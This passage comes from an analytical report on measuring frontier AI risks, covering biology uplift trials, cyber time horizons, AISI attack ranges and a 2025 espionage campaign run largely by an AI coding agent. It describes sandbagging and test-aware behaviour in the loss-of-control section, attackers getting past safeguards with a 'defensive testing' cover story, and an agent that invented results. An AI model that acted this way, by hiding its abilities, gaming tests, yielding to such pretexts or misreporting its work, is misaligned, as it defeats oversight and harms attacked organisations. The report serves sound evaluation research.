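So few people finished the trial that it was too small to answer its question reliably. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, which suggests that the models gave some help. Participants used the models imperfectly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. On DNA assembly, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents.

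The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR, one of whose staff helped run it. That is about $12,400 per participant, while UK AISI paid around $10 for an average cyber run at its largest token budget. METR considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money, since some question sets cost as much as the trial. Time is also an obstacle, because developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. They launched four frontier models while this trial was under way. METR therefore suggests running such trials about every six months, as a check on the faster tests that developers use for each release.

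Safety also limits what researchers can publish. Active Site's advisory board, which included virologists and national security experts, had to weigh the risks of publication before authorising it. OpenAI has not published the questions it created with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific on the unwritten know-how of weapon-making. Secrecy keeps the answers out of training data, but it also prevents most outside scientists from checking whether the questions are good. Cyber testers can publish many contest tasks because the flaws are in programs written for the contest.

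### Trials without a laboratory

Researchers can save months by testing biology skills on a computer instead of in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had no AI. The models often did better alone than with a novice. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting hazardous information.

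These results also have weaknesses. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, while the other 47 each worked under one condition. A few people found questions from two of the sets online. The 4.16 also isn't directly comparable to Active Site's 1.4, because the first measures accuracy on questions and the second measures success in a laboratory. The contrast does fit the view in the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Both trials used models from the same period, so differences between model generations can't explain much of the contrast.

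A planning trial tests more than exam questions do, but it needs experts to grade it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctoral training had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a 96-point scheme with 18 "critical failures", any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than a control group of six. But no one produced a complete procedure, and Anthropic had set 1.8 critical failures as the level it would consider notable.

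Anthropic acknowledges that even a perfect plan would still have to be carried out in a laboratory. The groups were small, and for chemical weapons the company relied on two experts. Its evaluation of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had similar limits. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, agreed that the model was unlikely to replace the rare expertise needed for novel chemical or biological weapons, but objected that the verdict depended heavily on slow, subjective grading by perhaps fewer than ten experts. For Mythos 5, released between those two models, Anthropic itself called its verdict on novel weapons "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

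### Why loss of control is harder still

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies CBRN risk as deliberate human misuse of a capable model. Because a person supplies the intention in a biological attack, testers can assume the attacker intends harm and measure only how much the model helps. To test for loss of control, they also have to find out what the model itself tends to do.

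Some abilities relevant to loss of control are fairly easy to test. Liu, Yu and colleagues, for example, checked whether models could install a working copy of themselves on another machine, which a tester can verify in much the same way as the result of a cyber test. But this ability is dangerous only in a model that would use it against its operators' wishes, and such tendencies are harder to observe. The Shanghai report, for example, defines dishonesty as making statements that contradict the model's own beliefs in order to mislead someone, so a tester has to know what the model believes to apply the definition.

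If a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 sessions, 1,000 independent test sessions have about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing it. At that rate, a million customer sessions would produce about 100 incidents on average. Cyber ability is much easier to establish, because one successful break-in is enough to prove it.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. A model may recognise a test, perhaps because the situation is too tidy or the temptation too convenient, and deliberately perform badly to hide what it can do, which researchers call "sandbagging". Sandbagging can make a capable model look weak in a cyber test, but a model cannot fake breaking into a server when software checks the result. In a test of tendencies, a model can pass by behaving well when a situation looks like a test, and the tester may be unable to distinguish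 this from a refusal the model would also make outside tests.

This difficulty grows as models become more capable. In Google DeepMind's early tests, the first Gemini models mostly did not modify their own systems because they failed to detect that they could. If a newer model detects the opportunity but does not act on it, testers have to work out why.

When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, which it was already using heavily for its own coding, it considered whether the model might tamper with systems or decisions from the inside, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals". No test measures such goals directly, so the company had to infer their absence from behaviour and other evidence.

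Mythos Preview also showed how much a short test can miss. The Institute for Security and Technology reports in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting its staff use the model more widely as an agent. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, while the company was monitoring internal use. Anthropic worried most about long sessions with network access, which were hard to test in advance. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model.

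Some of the most informative evidence about loss-of-control risk has come from cyber tests. In August 2026, after incidents in which models misbehaved during cyber evaluations, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A cyber test gives a model tools, a network and a difficult goal, so testers can see how the model pursues goals as well as whether it can break in. However, they learn how it pursues goals by accident, and only if they examine what it did during the test.

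### Why biology triggered safeguards first

Cyber capabilities were easier to test, but the first models to trigger stricter safeguards did so because of biological risks. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Filters checked users' prompts and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company also applied more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's parameters, including limits on how quickly data could leave its systems.

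Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed the stronger protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that its policy required them if a model reached a danger threshold, or if the company could not yet show that the model was sufficiently far below it. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them, but the company had begun to prepare for the next one. The decision was based partly on a trial in which Opus 4 notably helped people with the task of acquiring biological weapons. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, who mention this trial, note that earlier trials of the kind had extremely few participants, some only eight to ten.

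OpenAI did much the same on 17 July, when it rated ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical risk. It defined "High" as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. On unpublished questions about practical know-how, the model outscored an expert at the 80th percentile, but it did worse than the median expert at diagnosing faulty laboratory procedures. Specialists who tried it found that it could do days of research in minutes, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

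OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that a series of seemingly minor improvements could carry a model across it. This reasoning avoids the weakness of the 2024 cyber tests, in which testers compared each new model mainly with the last. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quotes a member of the company's staff who thought that a release without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card gives the same reason for applying the same rating to the company's next major model.

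OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent below "High" on cyber, and its tests supported that rating fairly directly. Neither this model nor its predecessors could complete the attack on the retailer's network unaided or with hints. They succeeded only when the testers supplied part of the solution code. In biology, by contrast, tests no longer ruled out danger as they once had. Developers could previously cite scores below those of experts, but in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

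Under this kind of uncertainty, a precautionary approach means acting first where the tests are least conclusive. In the simplest version of the argument, safeguards are worth having if the harm they can be expected to prevent exceeds their cost. If an attack would do a million times as much damage as the safeguards cost, they need only reduce its probability by more than one in a million. A pandemic could do enormous damage, and neither company could show that the probability was negligible. OpenAI could hold off on cyber safeguards because better tests gave it grounds for thinking its model was still too weak.

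Anthropic's decision is weaker evidence than OpenAI's of how the two domains compare. Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold, so cyber results could not have triggered ASL-3 in the same way. OpenAI had thresholds for both domains and reached a different conclusion for each.

Active Site's null result came out nine months after Anthropic's decision, and Opus 4 was among the models its participants used. The result does not mean the precautions were unnecessary, because the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect and covered only novices, not people with some training. Good filters also take months to build, so a company that waited for a decisive trial would have had to release its model without them or delay the release.

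### Do institutions measure what is easy to measure?

If institutions focus on the risks that are easiest to measure, they would be expected to neglect dangers that are hard to test, even ones they consider serious, and to improve their easiest tests fastest. Some evidence from 2026 fits this prediction. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic published results from several automated cyber tests, including ones on exploiting real software. Critics noted that Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for novel chemical or biological weapons since 28 May. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), on an open-weight model, listed an outside evaluation by Irregular devoted to cyber but none devoted to biology. Since 2023, UK AISI has moved from questioning models in a chat window to contest tasks and then simulated attacks, building harder tests as models improved.

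Other choices are difficult to explain this way. In July 2025 OpenAI listed seven kinds of biological and chemical evaluation and only two of cyber. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for Active Site's laborious trial. Anthropic gave outside reviewers a version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for the risk of dangerous autonomous behaviour. It disclosed no similar review for biological and chemical weapons, although autonomy is at least as hard to assess. Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated their cyber, deception and self-replication tests in February 2026 but left out biology and chemistry, although those tests had not needed a laboratory either.

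The virology scores are the strongest evidence that a test could be easy to run and produce a worrying result without becoming the basis for US government reviews of models. The scores were already alarming in early 2025, when the best models still could not complete OpenAI's cyber test on a simulated retailer. Companies responded to them, but the government did not make biology its criterion for review. A working exploit is clearer evidence of what a model can do than a high score on virology questions, which leaves room for argument about what a novice could do in a laboratory.

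A narrower version of the claim therefore fits best, namely that governments act more readily on results that need little interpretation. This is still only a hypothesis, because the American decision also had political causes. A large biological trial could test it. METR believes that Active Site has now established how novices perform without AI, so a later trial that found an improvement of, say, 15 percentage points would be much easier to interpret. If the US government received such a result and still selected models for review by their cyber capability alone, difficulty of measurement would no longer explain the choice.

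## 2025: measuring capability by length of task, and the first reported AI-run intrusions

In 2025 the British and American governments rewrote the mandates of their AI testing institutes. Both mandates listed cyberattacks alongside biological and chemical weapons, without ranking these dangers. Researchers began to measure models by the length of the tasks they can complete, so officials could follow progress as a trend. In November, Anthropic reported that its model had carried out most of an espionage campaign against real organisations.

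### New mandates for the testing institutes

At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, the British Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes the institute's focus as "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

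The change was smaller than the new name suggested. Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, added that it had focused on security from the start. The announcement does not mention loss of control, but ten days later a minister told Parliament that risks might also come "from the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). AISI continued to test for abilities that would help a model escape human control.

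US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. The new centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks. The tests would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Lutnick also gave CAISI commercial and diplomatic work, such as comparing American AI with that of adversaries and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation.

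Lutnick's list omits loss of control and nuclear weapons, and he did not define "demonstrable". A working exploit fits the word better than a high score on virology questions, but Lutnick also counted biological and chemical risks as demonstrable.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan is mainly a programme for winning a technological race, but one section covers testing frontier models, on the premise that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, these risks included new kinds of cyberattack and help with weapons of mass destruction, and CAISI was to evaluate them together with the developers. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) praised the passage on these risks but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on later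 executive orders and agency action. Neither the plan nor CAISI's mandate required companies to submit models, and neither set a level of cyber ability at which officials would step in.

### How a time horizon works

Success rates on a fixed set of hacking tasks are a poor guide to progress over several years, because older models fail nearly all the tasks and newer ones solve nearly all of them. Testers also keep replacing the tasks. In March 2025 METR proposed a measure that depends less on any one set of tasks, called the 50% time horizon (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time.

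The researchers start by timing people with relevant expertise as they do each task. Kwa and colleagues used two existing collections of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, and 66 shorter tasks of their own. The model then attempts the same tasks, and the researchers fit a logistic curve that relates its chance of success to the human time:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b·log₂ t)))

Here *P* is the probability that the model succeeds and *t* is the human time in minutes. Since log₂ 1 is zero, *a* alone determines the probability of success on one-minute tasks. Doubling a task's length raises log₂ *t* by one, which lowers *a* − *b*·log₂ *t* by *b*. If *b* is large, success therefore goes quickly from very likely to very unlikely as tasks get longer.

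Suppose the fit gives *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.6. The probability *P* is 50% when *a* − *b*·log₂ *t* is zero, because exp(0) is 1. Then log₂ *t* = 3/0.6 = 5, so the 50% horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes. For *P* to be 80%, *a* − *b*·log₂ *t* must equal ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.386. Then log₂ *t* = (3 − 1.386)/0.6, or about 2.69, so the 80% horizon is about 6.5 minutes. On this curve, the model has a 24% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 9% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

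The ratio between the two horizons depends only on *b*. A model with *a* = 6 and *b* = 1.2 also has a 50% horizon of 32 minutes, but its 80% horizon is about 14 minutes, more than twice that of the previous example. So two models with the same 50% horizon can differ a good deal in how much a user could rely on them.

The result also depends on the choice of curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes the wide gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons, and considers a simpler model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, so an agent that completes half of 32-minute tasks would complete a quarter of 64-minute tasks. Under this model the 80% horizon is always about 32% of the 50% horizon, which would make it 10.3 minutes in the example instead of 6.5.

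A horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the model spends on it. An agent with a 32-minute horizon may finish a task in two minutes or run for hours. The figure is also an average over tasks of a given length, and some tasks that humans do quickly are hard for AI, while some that take humans longer are easy.

Researchers estimate the trend by plotting the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fitting an exponential curve. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is 3.3-fold growth a year, and put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. They noted that the trend might have accelerated since 2024.

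### The first cyber estimates and AISI's trends report

METR's tasks mostly covered general software work. In June 2025 an independent researcher applied the same method to hacking, using five sets of security tasks. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports that the 50% horizon doubled roughly every five months but was only six minutes for the best models of the time.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, gives a very different horizon for the same period. It draws on two years of tests and more than 30 models. On AISI's own cyber tasks, the 50% horizon rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling about every eight months and called this an upper bound, so the true doubling time might be shorter.

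An hour is ten times Peters's six minutes, but the two projects used different tasks. Peters also gave each model only one attempt, and lists this as a limitation. Neither project timed people on all of its tasks, and the human times in AISI's December report were experts' estimates. Time horizons are therefore comparable only when they come from the same tasks and set-up. Doubling times are somewhat more reliable. If testers overestimate every human time by a factor of two, each model's horizon doubles but the rate of growth stays the same.

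AISI's other cyber results in the report showed that an agent's performance still depended on its scaffold, which includes the model's instructions and tools. Staff spent two weeks rewriting the instructions and refining the command-line tool, which raised the same model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one used.

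Models remained weak at attacks that required several stages. AISI had built a simulated network with nine flags along the route of an attack, and published results for the first three. It tested each flag separately, so a model that failed to find the first could still try the second. Models increasingly found the easiest flag but seldom found the other two.

The December 2025 report gave little reason to treat cyber as the only dangerous capability. AI was further ahead of human specialists in biology, where models scored up to 60% higher than people with doctorates on open-ended questions. In cyber, the best models still failed half of the apprentice-level tasks. In a separate AISI trial, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). On simplified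 self-replication tasks, the best success rate rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% by the summer of 2025.

The state of safeguards gave some reason to worry about cyber misuse. AISI had found jailbreaks that worked across a range of harmful requests for every system it tested. Biology was the best-defended area. An expert needed ten minutes to get one model to answer forbidden biological questions, but more than seven hours with another model released six months later. AISI usually found jailbreaks much more easily for harmful requests outside biology.

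### How the doubling time fell from eight months to under five

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. Doubling every 4.7 months means 5.9-fold growth a year, compared with 2.8-fold under the November 2025 estimate of eight months. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 34-fold at the faster rate and 8-fold at the slower one.

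AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post from May 2026, estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This estimate assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It is consistent with the December report's horizon of more than an hour, because that figure was for 50% reliability.

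A change in the period measured probably explains some of the faster growth. The December report plots progress from early 2023, while the February estimate starts with the reasoning models. If growth sped up in late 2024, a curve fitted from then will be steeper than one that includes the slower earlier years. AISI had also timed people on more than a third of its tasks by May 2026. The switch from 50% to 80% does not explain the faster growth, since AISI had found a doubling time of eight months at both levels in November.

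The May post added two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both did much better than even the 4.7-month trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it did not replace the 4.7-month figure. Epoch AI found a similar jump by combining about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

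Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, also estimated how quickly time horizons are growing, with help from ten security professionals. It found that they had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The best models it tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, had a 50% horizon of about three hours with two million tokens per task.

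| Estimate | Models from | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | up to mid-2025 | 50% | about 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | early 2023 onwards | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | late 2024 onwards | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 2024 onwards | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
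| METR's software tasks, as AISI calculated | late 2024 onwards | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

The estimates for recent models all fall between four and six months. Their agreement is good evidence that growth has been fast, but they are not fully independent. They are based on many of the same models and all use METR's method, so a flaw in that method would affect them all.

### What makes the estimates uncertain

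AISI's tests no longer contain enough long tasks to measure the best models. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt under the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Fitting the logistic curve requires tasks that the model sometimes fails. When it almost never fails, the data give a minimum for the horizon but almost no upper limit.

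The suite also contains few tasks at the highest skill level. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the suite had 96 tasks in July 2026. Of the 70 that AISI uses for comparisons over time, 18 are for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts.

Errors in the human times matter most for the long tasks. AISI has timed only a few people on the six longest tasks, and another expert might have been much faster or slower. An error that affects all tasks equally does not change the doubling time. But if experts overestimate the time long tasks take more than they do for short ones, the newest models will seem to have improved faster than they did, because long tasks separate them from older models.

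The number of models is also small. AISI refitted the curve leaving out one model at a time, and the estimated doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the result.

Token limits have a larger effect. In mid-2026 AISI's *More compute, more capability* examined the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, agents will therefore start to run out on tasks that take a person around an hour.

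AISI re-estimated the horizons with 50 million tokens per task. The 80% horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, and one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Older models gained less from the larger budget, so the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

These were AISI's latest cyber horizon estimates as of late October 2026, judging by its list of publications. AISI did not convert the steeper trend into months. A slope 1.6 times as steep would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9, but this is a rough estimate because the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period than the new comparison. The 14-hour figure is also uncertain because it is longer than any task in the suite and so depends on the shape of the fitted curve. AISI calculated the 2-hour figure with a different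 fitting method from the one it used in May, when Mythos Preview solved all the longest tasks, so the figure does not show a decline.

*More compute, more capability* suggests that these findings may not apply to every field, because larger budgets help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The accompanying paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), concludes that tests with small budgets may miss models' growing ability to use extra computing to get better results.

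Statisticians have questioned the logistic curve, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) relaxed this assumption for METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty hardly changes among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, but rises steadily with human time outside that range. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A run of short doubling times could partly reflect models passing through the 2-to-30-minute range.

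Nguyen and Fithian studied software tasks. AISI's hacking tasks may have a similar flat stretch, but this is unproven, and it could not explain the latest results because the newest models have time horizons well beyond 30 minutes. Growth remains fast after any of these corrections, and the largest one, for token limits, makes it faster. But the corrections leave room for error in any forecast of when models will reach a particular ability. AISI warns against treating its exponential curve as a prediction or a law.

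### The espionage campaign of September 2025

While AISI was preparing its trends report, Anthropic disclosed on 13 November 2025 that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against real organisations. Anthropic had detected the campaign in September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the account. The attackers built a program around the agent to divide the campaign into tasks and pass them to the model. They got past its safeguards by telling it that the work was defensive security testing. The model then searched for ways into about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. It found and exploited vulnerabilities, collected passwords, moved between machines, sorted the stolen data and wrote reports on its work. People intervened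 only at a few decision points. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. The attackers got into a small number of the targets.

Woodward and Rogoyski call it the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous attack conducted at scale outside a laboratory. Earlier reports of criminals and spies using language models had mostly described help with parts of an attack, such as writing phishing messages, translating, or speeding up malware development.

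The model overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, which limited its usefulness because the attackers had to check its work. An agent that falsely reports a working password wastes its operator's time, and trying the password may draw attention to the intrusion. Woodward and Rogoyski regard the need for checking as an obstacle to fully autonomous operations.

The low success rate is compatible with AISI's finding that models of the period struggled with multi-stage attacks. But an attacker with many targets doesn't need a reliable agent. An agent with a 10% chance against each of 30 independent targets would break into three on average, and would have a 96% chance of breaking into at least one. These numbers are only an illustration, because Anthropic did not publish a success rate for each target and the attackers could choose whom to attack. Still, an 80% horizon may be the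 right measure for a company that uses an agent but too strict for an attacker.

Independent analysts doubted that the campaign was as advanced as the headlines suggested. Its tools were unsophisticated and largely open source. The new elements were how the attackers coordinated these tools and how many targets they could handle. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. Organisations that had fixed these weaknesses would have been much harder to enter.

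The 80–90% figure is also difficult to interpret. It is Anthropic's estimate of the model's share of the tactical work, and a company can observe activity on its own service far better than what attackers do elsewhere. Human operators chose the targets, built the program that ran the agent and approved the important steps. Even if they did only 10% of the work by volume, the campaign may have depended on it. Outsiders had little means of checking Anthropic's account because it did not include the internet addresses or file signatures that other security teams could have used to look for traces of the attack.

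Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how people saw its models. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI developers mix product releases with announcements about how dangerous their systems might be, partly because they need to raise money. But the disclosure was also embarrassing for Anthropic, because the attackers had used a cover story to get past its safeguards. Its central claim is that an agent performed many steps of real intrusions with little supervision, which is plausible given what models could do in tests by then. It is unclear how much the agent helped the attackers, because nobody knows how many of the same organisations they could have entered with ordinary tools and more staff.

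### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

Companies had been trying to distinguish AI help for a human attacker from attacks carried out without human help, and the campaign fell between the two. OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, dropping the low and medium ratings and keeping only High and Critical.

Under the revised framework, a model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It can do so by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases such a model.

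OpenAI rates a model's capability as Critical if the model can, with no person stepping in, discover unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems that are in actual use, and build working exploits for them. A model also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, and first gave a model that rating in the second half of 2026.

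The definitions contain no numbers, and neither level corresponds to a time horizon. "Reasonably hardened" could describe most company networks or only well-run ones. OpenAI therefore has to judge whether a set of test results amounts to High capability. The GTG-1002 campaign shows how hard that can be. A model let a group attack many targets at once, which suggests that it removed a bottleneck, but people still made key decisions and most of the attacks failed.

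OpenAI first treated a model as having High capability in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. It had used the same reasoning for ChatGPT agent and biological weapons almost seven months earlier.

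The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex included automated monitoring and a programme that gave vetted security professionals fuller access. Lyptus Research estimated the model's time horizon at about three hours, though the token budget again affected the result. The Decoder reports that the horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with more tokens. OpenAI's controls could restrict only its own model, and in June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's narrow cyber tasks.

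## Early 2026: attacks on simulated networks and the search for unknown flaws

By early 2026 the best models had solved most of the puzzles that testers had written for them. Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, told a US House subcommittee that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task in Cybench (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). In 2024 the best model had solved 17.5% of them.

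AISI's own capture-the-flag suite was also becoming less useful for comparing frontier models. Every current frontier model had solved all of its basic tasks since at least February 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but a year later UK AISI recorded a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview. In a comparison from the end of April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% at that level, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The expert-level tasks still separated the top two models from the rest, but the gap between those two was within the margin of error.

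*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* counts a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts, so a single lucky solve is not enough. On 71 of AISI's puzzles, newer models had more tasks within reach, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens. The improvements in reach and consistency were largest on the harder tasks.

### Why long attacks need a different test

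Unlike a puzzle, which tests one skill at a time, an intrusion has many steps and can fail at any of them. If an attack has 32 steps that must all succeed, an agent with an independent 95% chance at each will complete it about 19% of the time (0.95³²). An agent with a 99% chance at each step will complete it about 72% of the time, even though the two agents would look almost the same on single tasks.

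The steps in a real attack are not independent, and an agent that fails at one can often try again. But it also has to plan, because a password from one machine may work on another machine or on none, and the agent may not need it until hours later. It has to notice when a promising route is a dead end, go back, and remember what it has already tried.

Models that do well on puzzles can be bad at carrying out a whole attack. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes tests built around such attacks, reports that models often manage individual tasks such as writing code or analysing a network, but then fail when they must put the tasks in order, follow a branching plan, or repair errors that their own actions caused. Irregular bases each scenario on an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what must be in place before each step. The real operations that such tests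 imitate can take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*.

### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

AISI built two cyber ranges to test long attacks. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no usernames or passwords, and has to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach the database, it must survey the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse engineer software. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

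"Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. It has only seven steps, but it proved harder for the models. An agent must get through ordinary IT systems before it reaches the control equipment.

The institute gives the agent Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with security tools, and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. No model can process that much text at once, so the agent's software compresses its history during the attempt. The agent receives feedback on whether it has completed the whole attack, but not on partial progress.

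AISI records partial progress. The attack in "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and a run's score is the share of steps the agent completes. This lets AISI compare models that never finish the attack, and none finished it until April 2026. The score's weakness is that it counts every step equally, although some take an expert minutes and others take hours.

### Results from March to May 2026

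In March, AISI published a study in which it and Irregular tested seven models on the two ranges. The oldest model, GPT-4o, dated from August 2024 and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", and Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8.

Raising the limit to 100 million tokens increased Opus 4.6's average by 59%, to about 15.6 steps, at a cost of about £65 an attempt. An attacker would need no extra skill to get this improvement, because it comes only from letting the agent run longer.

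The best single run in the study completed 22 steps, more than two-thirds of the total. The institute estimated that an expert would need about 6 hours for those steps, less than half of the 14 hours it estimated for the whole attack. By April it had raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours. On "Cooling Tower", the most recent models averaged fewer than 1.5 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

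Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", and GPT-5.5 became the second three weeks later. In May, AISI reported that a later saved version of Mythos Preview had also completed "Cooling Tower".

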